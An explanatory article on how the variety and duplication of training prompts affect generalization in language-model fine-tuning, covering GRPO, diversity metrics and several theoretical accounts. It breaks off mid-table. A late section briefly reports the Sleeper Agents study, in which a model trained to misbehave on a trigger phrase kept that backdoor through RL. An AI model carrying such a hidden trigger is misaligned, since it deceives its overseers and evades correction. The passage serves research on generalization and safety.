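# Prompt diversity and duplication in the fine-tuning of language models, and their effect on generalization

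## What is a prompt distribution, and when is it homogeneous?

Developers train a large language model, a program that predicts text, in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards and uses far less data, developers train the model on a chosen set of prompts to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems. A prompt here means all the text the model receives before it answers: the question, any fixed wording around it, and any system message (standing instructions the developer places before the conversation) or other context.

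A prompt distribution is the set of training prompts together with how often training draws each one. It is homogeneous to the degree that its prompts are alike. They may be copies of one text, thousands of different questions in one layout, or arithmetic questions that otherwise vary. Researchers study how the variety of training prompts affects the model's response when users send prompts that training didn't cover.

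### How fine-tuning uses prompts

A model fresh from pretraining does not reliably answer questions, because it has only learned to continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), such a model might follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with sample answers. Training raises the probability of each sample answer, token by token, given its prompt. Developers usually exclude the prompt's tokens from the training loss, so the model learns what to write after that sort of prompt rather than how to write prompts.

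In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from sample answers. A scoring system rates them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers, for instance by comparing the final number in a math answer with the known solution. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and they call each answer sampled during training a rollout.

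The prompt sets can be small. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the RL stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million examples for instruction tuning but only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. Ten thousand prompts can cover much of school mathematics, but not the range of things people ask a chatbot.

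### What the training objective scores

Textbook reinforcement learning deals with an agent that passes through a series of states and chooses an action in each. The language-model version is simpler. The state is a prompt from the dataset, the action is the complete answer, and in the standard setup the episode ends there. Writing $D$ for the prompt distribution, $\pi$ for the policy and $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training tries to maximize

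$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The inner average is over the answers the policy might give to one prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before RL. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

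Both terms are averaged over $D$, so an answer to a prompt outside $D$ receives neither a score nor a penalty. The penalty therefore keeps the model close to its starting point only on the training prompts, though people often describe it without that limit. Suppose $D$ contains only math questions, and two policies behave identically on math but give opposite medical advice. The objective has the same value for both. Training on math can still change the medical advice as a side effect, because the same network weights produce all of the model's answers.

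Duplicating a prompt increases its weight in the outer average. If one prompt fills 901 of 1,000 rows in a dataset, and training draws rows uniformly, that prompt has 90.1% of the weight in $J$.

How a score turns into a change in the model depends on the algorithm. Much of the work on RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts and gives each one an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

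$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the policy solves a problem in two of eight attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

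If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. Strictly, the formula is then undefined, but *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the part of the update that depends on reward then vanishes, leaving only the KL penalty, if the run uses one. The same happens when all eight answers are wrong. In both cases, the model learns nothing about the task from the eight rollouts.

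This happens often. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rewards agree is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, that chance is less than 1% when $p=0.5$, 43% when $p=0.9$, and 92% when $p=0.99$. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) measured this on a pool of 37,970 math prompts. Before any training, the small model Qwen3-1.7B got either none or all of its eight attempts right on 51.4% of them. So the distribution of prompts that update the model can differ greatly from the distribution in the dataset, and the difference depends on the model as much as on the dataset. It also changes during training, as prompts that were too hard become solvable and others become too easy. Many developers filter their prompts by difficulty for this reason.

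### Six ways for prompts to be alike

Prompts can be diverse in several senses, and in practice a training set can be diverse in one sense but not in another. For example, a training set built around the arithmetic question "A shop has 12 apples and sells 5. How many are left?" could be uniform along any of the six axes below. The middle column changes the question along that axis alone, as nearly as possible, and the last column gives the test that would show whether the uniformity had done harm.

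| What the training prompts share | The apple question, altered on that axis | Matching test of generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text (copies) | "A farmer has 30 hens and buys 4. How many hens are there now?" | New questions of the same kind |
| Wording (paraphrases) | "After selling 5 of its 12 apples, how many does a shop still have?" | Familiar questions in new wording |
| Template | The same question, followed by "Reply with the number only" in place of "Reason step by step and put the answer in a box" | A new answer format |
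| Domain | "Which acid gives apples their sharp taste?" | Questions from a new domain |
| Difficulty | "Each day a shop sells a third of the apples it has. After three days 8 are left. How many were there at first?" | New questions, harder or easier |
| Setting | A software agent opens the shop's stock file, reads 12, subtracts the day's 5 sales and saves the new total | The same skill in a new setting |

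A template, in the third row, is the fixed wording and layout around each question, including instructions about the format of the answer. The setting is the situation the model works in, such as a chat with a user or a task it carries out with software tools. Difficulty, unlike the other axes, is defined only relative to a particular model. The apple question might be a fair challenge for a very small network but is trivial for any current chatbot.

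Real datasets are usually varied on some axes and uniform on others. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on more than 50,000 math problems from a collection whose compilers had already removed duplicates. The set is diverse if measured by the number of distinct questions, but all of them are about mathematics and came with the same opening instruction, which cast the model as a math assistant and asked it to think step by step. Whether the set counts as diverse depends on which of these axes one expects to matter.

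Papers also differ in which test results they call "out-of-domain". *DeepSeekMath* reports RL on English word problems and competition problems with written-out reasoning, and it counts every other benchmark as out-of-domain, including Chinese math tests and tests in which the model may use tools, though all of these are still mathematics. Tan and colleagues count unseen math benchmarks as in-domain and keep "out-of-domain" for code, logic puzzles and science. A claim that a model "generalizes out of domain" could therefore mean either that it solves a different set of math problems or that it has become better at programming.

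Tests also tend to differ from the training prompts in several ways at once. For a model trained on math, a programming benchmark has new questions, new wording, a new domain and, in the study by Tan and colleagues, its own prompt template. If the model does badly, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the domain or the template was the cause. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed.

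### Counting prompts that are nearly the same

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of distinct prompts. A computer can find exact copies with very little computation, but two texts that differ by one comma count as distinct, so dataset builders also look for near-duplicates. They often use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words (or short word sequences) that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either.

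Word overlap is good at finding questions that share a template but use different numbers, and poor at finding paraphrases. If "sells 5" in the apple question is changed to "sells 7", the two versions share 11 words out of 13, a similarity of 0.85, although they have different answers. The paraphrase in the table has the same meaning as the original but shares only 7 words out of 19, a similarity of 0.37.

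Comparing every pair is also slow, since a million prompts form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. It uses a hash function to assign each word a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. For an ideal hash function, the chance that two prompts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with, say, 100 hash functions gives each prompt a short signature, and the share of positions at which two signatures match estimates the similarity. The software then groups prompts that agree on part of their signature and compares only within the groups. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts how well a model will score after fine-tuning, before the full run, from 24 features that include a MinHash estimate of near-duplicates.

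None of this accounts for how unevenly the rows are spread across prompts. A dataset of 1,000 rows in which one prompt appears 901 times and 99 others appear once each has 100 distinct prompts. A dataset in which 100 prompts appear ten times each has the same number of distinct prompts but is clearly more diverse.

Ecologists met the same difficulty in counting species. Their solution, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, carried over to machine learning, is the effective number: the exponential of the entropy,

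$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of rows that prompt $i$ takes up. When all shares are equal, this is simply the count. For the lopsided dataset, the common prompt contributes $-0.901\ln 0.901\approx 0.094$ and the 99 rare ones together contribute $-99\times 0.001\ln 0.001\approx 0.684$. The sum is 0.778, and its exponential is about 2.2. By this measure the 1,000 rows are as diverse as a dataset split evenly between two prompts and a bit. Whether the model learns only about as much from them as it would from two prompts is a separate question, and arithmetic cannot settle it. The 99 rare prompts still make up a tenth of the training data.

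The effective number treats any two prompts that are not identical as completely different. The Vendi score of Friedman and Dieng instead uses a similarity function, supplied by the user, that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for items with nothing in common. The method puts the similarities of all $n$ items into an $n\times n$ table, divides by $n$ and computes the eigenvalues of the result. These numbers describe how the table's content spreads over independent directions, and here they add up to 1. The method then applies the formula above to the eigenvalues in place of the shares. Two prompts with similarity 0 score 2, and two identical prompts score 1. With similarity 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.4. Exact copies count as a single prompt with their combined share, so the 1,000-row dataset again scores 2.2 if its 100 distinct prompts have nothing in common,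 and lower if they resemble one another.

The similarity function usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that related texts lie close together. The choice of embedding determines which kinds of difference affect the score. For example, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested an embedding built to capture writing style and found, as they expected, that it could not detect differences in subject matter.

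The same study tested 21 diversity measures on collections of 10,000 items, varying one property at a time: how many categories a collection contained (variety), how evenly the items were spread across them (balance) and how far apart the categories were (disparity). No measure responded to only one property. Graph Entropy, which summarizes a network of links between the items, did best overall, followed by the Vendi score. The average distance between pairs of items, the field's most common measure, did worse than several alternatives. Nearly all the measures were less reliable on sentences from Wikipedia than on artificial data, so a modest difference between two datasets' scores is weak evidence that one is more diverse.

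### Does any measure predict generalization?

A dataset can score well on any of these measures and still be varied in ways that make no difference to training. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, tried to measure the variation that does affect training by using each example's gradient, the direction in which training on that example would push the network's weights. To a first approximation, training on one example helps with another in proportion to how closely their gradients align. Two problems that read quite differently but push the weights the same way are therefore close to duplicates for training purposes.

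Their measure, G-Vendi, is the Vendi score with gradients in place of embeddings. A small ready-made model with half a billion parameters computes a gradient for each prompt together with its answer. This model need not be the one that developers want to train. The method scales every gradient to the same length and compresses it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves the angles between gradients. It then takes the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, as before.

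To test it, Jung and colleagues had a large model write 1.5 million examples for each of two tasks, math problems and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). They drew 300 subsets of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples, varying in diversity, and fine-tuned a model on each. Drawing every subset from a common pool kept the quality of the data roughly constant. They then scored each model on seven benchmarks for its task that were unlike the material used to seed the pool, and compared the models' ranking by score with their training sets' ranking by diversity.

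The study included more than 300 training runs. In its main comparison, among training sets of 100,000 examples, the rank correlation between G-Vendi and this out-of-distribution performance was 0.90 for math and 0.89 for inference, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlations were 0.75 and 0.84 for the Vendi score on ordinary text embeddings, and 0.74 and 0.66 for the entropy of two-word sequences. Models trained on 10,000 varied examples often did better on the unfamiliar benchmarks than models trained on 100,000 less varied ones. On test questions from the same sources as the seed material, the size of the training set mattered more than its diversity.

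A smaller and perhaps more instructive experiment in the same paper compared two sets of generated math problems. The first used 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of imaginary people, which steer the topic and phrasing), and the second used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The first set therefore had more varied reasoning, and the second had more varied surface detail. With 10,000 training examples from each, the model trained on the first set scored 54.8 on the out-of-distribution measure, and the model trained on the second scored 38.2. G-Vendi ranked the two sets in the same order, but the embedding version reversed it, giving the first set 22.0 and the second 24.5.

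How far this generalizes is less clear. All of the runs were supervised fine-tuning, most of them on a language model with one billion parameters or, for the inference task, on an older type of network. A check on five subsets with other models, including one with eight billion parameters, showed the same trend. "Out-of-distribution" for the math models meant other math tests, so the correlation of 0.9 is evidence about new questions but little evidence about new domains or settings. Su and colleagues also caution that a measure can track performance because it picks up something else that helps, so the correlation does not prove that diversity is responsible. Fixing the size and source of the data makes such an alternative less likely but does not rule it out. Other researchers have still used G-Vendi to choose diverse data for pretraining (*Spokes*, 2026).

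### Diversity of prompts and diversity of answers

Many papers use "diversity" to mean variety among a trained model's answers rather than among its training prompts. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) samples several responses to each prompt, measures how much they differ, and averages the result over prompts. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) applies the Vendi score to a model's outputs and interprets it as the effective number of distinct ideas. The same score is used to measure the diversity of training sets, but neither kind of diversity guarantees the other. A model trained on 100,000 varied prompts can still give every user the same joke, and the fine-tuning itself can reduce the variety of its answers.

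G-Vendi falls between the two because it uses the gradient of an answer given its prompt, so one prompt paired with many different answers would score above 1. The variety of answers affects GRPO only through their rewards. If eight rollouts reach eight different wrong totals for the apple question, they all receive zero reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

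## Why would the choice of training prompts affect behavior on other prompts?

Fine-tuning changes a model's answers to prompts outside the training set only as a side effect. Researchers explain these side effects in several ways, and the explanations differ on how much a more varied set of prompts would help.

### The part of a gradient that templates share

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, start from the gradient that each template produces. Suppose training uses $K$ templates, and let $G_k$ be the average gradient over all questions when they appear in template $k$. Lu and colleagues split it in two:

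$$G_k = G_{\text{shared}} + \xi_k.$$

The shared part contains the changes that improve mathematical reasoning in every template. The specific part $\xi_k$ comes from template $k$'s wording, the layout it requires and the reward for following that layout. A run with a single template follows both parts at every step. A run that picks a template at random for each question follows the average of the $G_k$, where the shared part stays the same size but the specific parts may cancel.

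How much the template-specific parts $\xi_k$ cancel depends on how closely their directions align. If they all have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two is $\rho$ (0 for unrelated directions, 1 for the same direction), then the average of $K$ of them has $\sqrt{1/K+(1-1/K)\rho}$ times the original length. With 13 templates, the number Lu and colleagues used for two of their three models, 28% of the length remains if $\rho=0$ and 73% if $\rho=0.5$. At $\rho=0.5$, even an unlimited number of templates would leave about 71%. Averaging therefore helps only if the specific parts are less consistently aligned across templates than the shared part is.

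That condition fails when all the templates share a quirk. In *PrAg-PO*, some templates include instructions to put tags around the reasoning and others include instructions to check the work, but the scoring program always looks for the final answer inside a box. Averaging doesn't weaken the habit of boxing answers, because the scoring program rewards it under every template. Averaging also does little if one template supplies 90% of the rows, since the average is then mostly that template's gradient.

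The specific parts cancel exactly if the shared part is defined as the mean of the $G_k$, so the split alone is not evidence of anything. The empirical claim is that the mean over the training templates also improves answers in a template outside the set. Lu and colleagues do report higher math scores from training on mixed templates than on a single one, measured with one default template.

### A toy model of an unseen template

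A toy model can illustrate the effect of $K$, though it doesn't describe a real network. The policy chooses between a right and a wrong action, and it chooses the right one with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In template $k$, the logit $z$ equals $s+t_k$, where $s$ is a weight shared by all templates and $t_k$ is a weight specific to that template. All the weights start at zero, so the policy initially chooses the right action 50% of the time.

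Every training step raises $s$, but only steps that use template $k$ raise $t_k$. With $K$ templates drawn equally often, $s$ grows $K$ times as fast as each $t_k$. If training stops when the logit in the training templates reaches $L$, then $s=L\cdot K/(K+1)$. An unseen template still has a template weight of zero, so its logit is $s$.

The last column of the table below adds a shared quirk, a third weight that is active in every training template but not in the unseen one. This weight grows as fast as $s$, so $s=L\cdot K/(2K+1)$.

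| Training templates ($L=4$) | Right action, seen template | Unseen template | Unseen template, if the training templates share a quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 79.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 96.1% | 85.5% |
| 13 | 98.2% | 97.6% | 87.3% |
| No limit | 98.2% | 98.2% | 88.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few templates. The number of questions does not enter the formula, so ten thousand questions in one template still count as $K=1$. Longer training helps too. With one template and $L=8$, the unseen template also reaches 98.2%. With a constant step size, however, reaching $L=8$ takes about 50 times as many steps as reaching $L=4$, because the gradient shrinks as the right action becomes nearly certain.

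The same reasoning applies to domains or settings in place of templates. A dataset of 50,000 math problems in 13 templates has $K=13$ for templates but $K=1$ for domains. The toy model is probably too optimistic in that its shared weight only rises, so training never makes the policy worse in an unseen template.

### A model as a mixture of policies

Training can make unseen prompts worse if it selects among whole patterns of behavior. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a weighted mixture of $N$ policies,

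$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x).$$

Each component $\pi_i$ is a conditional policy, so it may behave differently on different kinds of prompt. In this account, training changes the weights $w_i$ but not the components.

Barzdukas and colleagues work out what gradient ascent does to the weights when each $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$ for an adjustable number $\eta_i$. If $r_i$ is component $i$'s average reward on the training prompts and $\bar R$ is the whole mixture's, then

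$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R).$$

Components with above-average reward gain weight, and the others lose it. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every component with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight, provided the rewards are not all equal. Among components tied for the highest reward, one that starts with more weight than another increases its lead. Since a component's reward $r_i$ is measured only on the training prompts, two policies that differ only in their medical advice earn the same reward in training on math, and their starting weights determine which one gains on the other.

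To test the idea, the researchers built such a mixture from two policies, "Alice" and "Bob". They put a tag above each multiple-choice science question, either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered questions tagged A correctly and refused those tagged B, and Bob did the reverse. Every answer began with the policy's name, so the researchers could see which was active. They wrote out both policies' answers to 375 questions under both tags, 1,500 transcripts in all, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on them until it answered under each name about half the time.

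They then ran GRPO on 480 prompts, all tagged A, and rewarded only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions tagged A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions tagged B. Gemma had scored 65.1% before any of this training, close to the 63% on A, so the drop on B was not due to a loss of scientific knowledge. RL on prompts tagged B produced the reverse pattern.

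The result held for three other models, including a 27-billion-parameter model whose accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the trained tag and fell from 44% to zero under the other. It also held in a version without tags, where Alice answered science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, and Bob did the opposite. RL on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34% and lowered accuracy on science questions from 37% to zero. In another version, the policies had no names and differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. RL under the tag where the Chinese policy gave answers raised the share of Chinese reasoning under the other tag from 40% to 95% and lowered accuracy there from 55% to 11%.

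A larger version shows how variety would help on this account. It had six tags, A to F, and twenty policies, one for each way of choosing three tags to answer and three to refuse. RL on A, D and F together raised accuracy on those tags to about 60% and lowered it to zero on B, C and E. Training on A alone would leave ten of the twenty policies tied for the highest reward, training on A and D would leave four, and training on all three leaves one. Adding a new kind of prompt therefore rules out the policies that fail on it, while adding more prompts of a kind already in the set rules out no others.

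These are existence proofs that use purpose-built models, which Barzdukas and colleagues call "model organisms". The term is also in the title of the conference version, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*. None of the twenty policies answered under all six tags, so RL had no general policy to select. If there had been one, it would have tied with the winner on A, D and F, and the starting weights would have affected the result. Nobody knows how closely an ordinary pretrained model resembles this kind of mixture, or how much weight its general policies start with.

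Selection can also leave behavior on other prompts unchanged. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study that Barzdukas and colleagues contrast with theirs, supervised training taught a model to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, and RL on prompts without the phrase did not remove this behavior. The mixture account also explains this result. A policy that misbehaves only after the trigger earns full reward on prompts without it, so training doesn't reduce that policy's weight.

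### What a generalization bound guarantees

Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee that needs no account of the mechanism. A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") sets a floor under a model's average score on new prompts, given its score on the prompts at hand. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the first useful bounds for RLVR on models with billions of parameters. Suppose a developer draws $m$ prompts independently from a distribution $D$, samples $n$ answers to each and scores every answer between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

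$$R\;\ge\;\hat R-\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $R$ is the average reward on new prompts from $D$, $\hat R$ is the average on the $m$ prompts, and $C$ is the number of bits needed to describe how fine-tuning changed the weights. $C$ matters because $C$ bits can describe up to $2^C$ different changes, and the more possible changes there are, the more likely it is that one of them scores well on the $m$ prompts by luck. The penalty shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

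Ordinary fine-tuning changes far too many parameters for the bound to be useful. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a teacher model with RL, then trained a student to imitate it. The student was the same base model with only 3,984 adjustable parameters, each rounded to one of five values. The math student's changes fit in 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. With 456,285 math prompts, the square root in the bound is 7.7 percentage points. Across math, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the students' actual scores and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

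With 10,000 prompts, the penalty for the same changes would be 52 points. That leaves almost no guarantee, but a model trained on 10,000 prompts may still generalize well.

$m$ also doesn't measure how many prompts the training needed. Zhu and colleagues list 200 steps of 64 prompts for the teacher and the same for the student, so the math run can have used at most 25,600 of its 456,285 prompts. The theorem holds regardless of how the developer found the changes, and most of the prompts served only to certify the result.

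Copied prompts don't add to $m$ because they aren't independent draws. If a developer draws 10,000 problems and copies each one ten times, $m$ is still 10,000. Similarly, rewriting 100 seed problems in thousands of styles gives something closer to 100 independent draws than to thousands. Repeats that occur by chance in independent draws do count, but the guarantee then concerns an average over a lopsided distribution. If one prompt makes up 90% of $D$, a model could fail on every other prompt and still have an average reward of 0.9.

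The bound also doesn't apply to prompts from another distribution, because $R$ is an average over $D$ and the proof compares it only with a sample from $D$. The Alice policy could satisfy an excellent bound on questions tagged A and still refuse every question tagged B. Zhu and colleagues prove a second bound for a new distribution, but it requires prompts from that distribution and a way to score the answers, so in effect the developer has to run a test on the new distribution.

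### If the ability is already there

None of this settles how much a model has to learn from its prompts. According to the elicitation hypothesis, RL mostly raises the probability of what the base model can already do. The superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023 is an older counterpart for instruction tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quotes it as the view that "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". On this view, fine-tuning mainly teaches the model which format to use. The paper estimates that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes only kilobytes of information. The sub-kilobyte students of Zhu and colleagues fit this well, although Zhu and colleagues describe the result as new capabilities.

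If this is right, a few prompts might be enough, because each would only have to create a situation where the better behavior gets more reward than the worse. The prompts would not have to supply any knowledge.

The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions. The trained versions solved more problems at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' advantage. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning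 for 24 of them.

Later work mostly agrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model, always giving its most probable answer, got right only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from. Problems that only one model in a pair could solve in eight attempts accounted for a net gain of at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. The rest of the gain came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often. Yang's starting models had already learned to reason at length, so they may have had less to gain.

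Other researchers dispute the hypothesis. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves simple steps until the model can chain them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts allowed, $k$, because the base model has a 6% chance of solving the problem in 64 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,024. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a little guidance from a teacher on selected problems at the edge of the model's ability, so that some rollouts succeed and GRPO has something to reinforce. This improved pass@256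 more consistently than plain RLVR did. For supervised training, *Represented but misread* (2026) cites findings that the gains keep growing with the amount of data, which a purely superficial change would not explain.

### What each account predicts

| Account | More prompts of the same kind | New kinds of prompt | Behavior on kinds still unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and specific gradients | Little help with an unseen template | Steady gains that soon level off, unless the new kinds share a quirk | Improves, but less than on the training prompts |
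| Mixture of policies | No help once one policy has won | Gains come in jumps, when a new kind rules out a policy that fails elsewhere | Can improve, stay the same or fall to zero |
| PAC-Bayes bound | The guarantee tightens as $1/\sqrt m$ if the draws are independent | The guarantee covers a broader distribution | No prediction |
| Elicitation | Little gain after the first few | Little gain, unless they call on a different ability | Improves wherever the same ability is useful |

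Elicitation and the mixture account both describe training as selection among behaviors the model already has, but they differ on how the model will behave on prompts unlike those it was trained on. A few training prompts could be enough to bring out an ability on similar prompts while still favoring a policy that withholds it on others. An experiment that varies the number of distinct training prompts but tests only on similar ones therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts.

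## How much does instruction tuning depend on varied instructions?

Early instruction-tuning projects chose their data in different ways. The FLAN Collection (2023) pooled existing language tasks from many categories. Self-Instruct (2022) had a language model write new instructions, which made datasets larger but risked lowering their quality. LIMA (2023) used a few carefully chosen examples. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, credit this work with showing that mixing task categories helps a model follow new instructions, and that the quality of examples matters more than their quantity. But real datasets differ at the same time in the number of tasks, the number of examples and the quality of the answers, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributes.

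### Many rules or many examples of each

Zhang and colleagues therefore used an artificial task in which they could vary the instruction and the input separately. Each example pairs a rewriting rule with a string of letters, and the model must replace the first part of the string that matches the rule. Given the rule "an → ot" and the string "banana", the right output is "botana". The task has some theoretical generality because an ordered list of such rules (a Markov algorithm) can carry out any computation.

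In one paper, researchers trained small networks from scratch on a million examples each, then tested them on 100,000 examples with new rules. Each training set applied $I$ rules to $S$ strings each, so more rules meant fewer examples per rule. Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one, even with over 3,000 examples of every rule, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. Accuracy jumped at around 400 rules, though the paper elsewhere puts the threshold at 500.

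In a harder version of the task, some rules did not apply to their string, and the model had to copy the string unchanged. Networks trained on few rules copied every time. If half the test cases had required copying, these networks would have scored 50% without being able to follow any new instruction.

Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were too alike. Zhang and colleagues restricted the strings in the rules to one of three patterns: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks (abcabc) or mirrored blocks (abccbaabc). A network trained on one pattern could apply new rules that followed it just as strictly, but scored zero on rules that followed it more loosely or not at all. Combining repeated letters with repeated blocks didn't help, but combining all three patterns did, provided the training set had more than 500 rules.

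Variety in the inputs also helped. In one test, the text to be replaced occurred from one to twenty times in the string. With 500 rules, networks scored at most 7% if the text occurred the same number of times in every training string, while a network trained on five different numbers of occurrences scored 62%, but with 200 rules every network scored zero.

Zhang and colleagues then made some rules much more common than others. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply as the distribution became more uneven, probably because the rarest rules hardly appeared and too few others remained to reach the threshold. With 10,000 or 100,000 rules, the imbalance did little harm. A low effective number of prompts therefore does not by itself prevent generalization, as long as enough different instructions still appear a few times each.

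The thresholds probably don't carry over to pretrained models, which have seen many kinds of instructions before fine-tuning starts. The only pretrained model in the study was Llama-2 7B, which had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters. More distinct instructions helped here too, and with few instructions the model solved only the cases that needed no change. In all these experiments, though, a "new instruction" is a new rule in a familiar format. By the six axes of sameness, that is closer to a new question than to a new template or domain.

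### Real instructions, and a case for repetition

*Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) repeated the symbolic experiments and added real data. DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model with 6.7 billion parameters, averaged 64.2% on four coding benchmarks after fine-tuning on 20,000 coding examples. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1%, while replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5%. A model trained on 75,000 coding examples scored 66.4%. The model with 2,000 replacements beat it by 0.7 points, which is too small a lead to mean much on benchmarks of a few hundred problems, but it suggests that the extra 55,000 coding examples added little.

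For a general-purpose model, the gain was larger and mostly in following explicit instructions about the answer. Mistral 7B averaged 39.1 across a range of benchmarks after training on 20,000 examples of math, coding and logic, and 44.9 when general instructions replaced half of them. Its score on IFEval, which tests this skill, rose from 25.3 to 43.9, while its average on the other benchmarks rose only from 47.3 to 49.0.

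Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a case where repetition worked better than variety. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on math problems with long worked solutions, for 640 updates of 32 examples each. One run used 2,500 examples eight times each, and the other used 20,000 examples once each. The run with fewer examples scored 61.7% against 48.0% on the AIME 2024 math competition, and 59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Long solutions are hard to learn, and one pass was apparently not enough. Eight passes through all 20,000 examples gave the best scores (66.0% and 63.3%), but that run also processed eight times as much text.

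The content of the answers can matter more than the variety of the prompts. Ren and colleagues compared two copies of the same model. They trained one on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, with answers that included long reasoning. They trained the other on 20,000 varied math problems with answers that contained only a short final solution.

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
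|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| One game, long reasoning | 41.7% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
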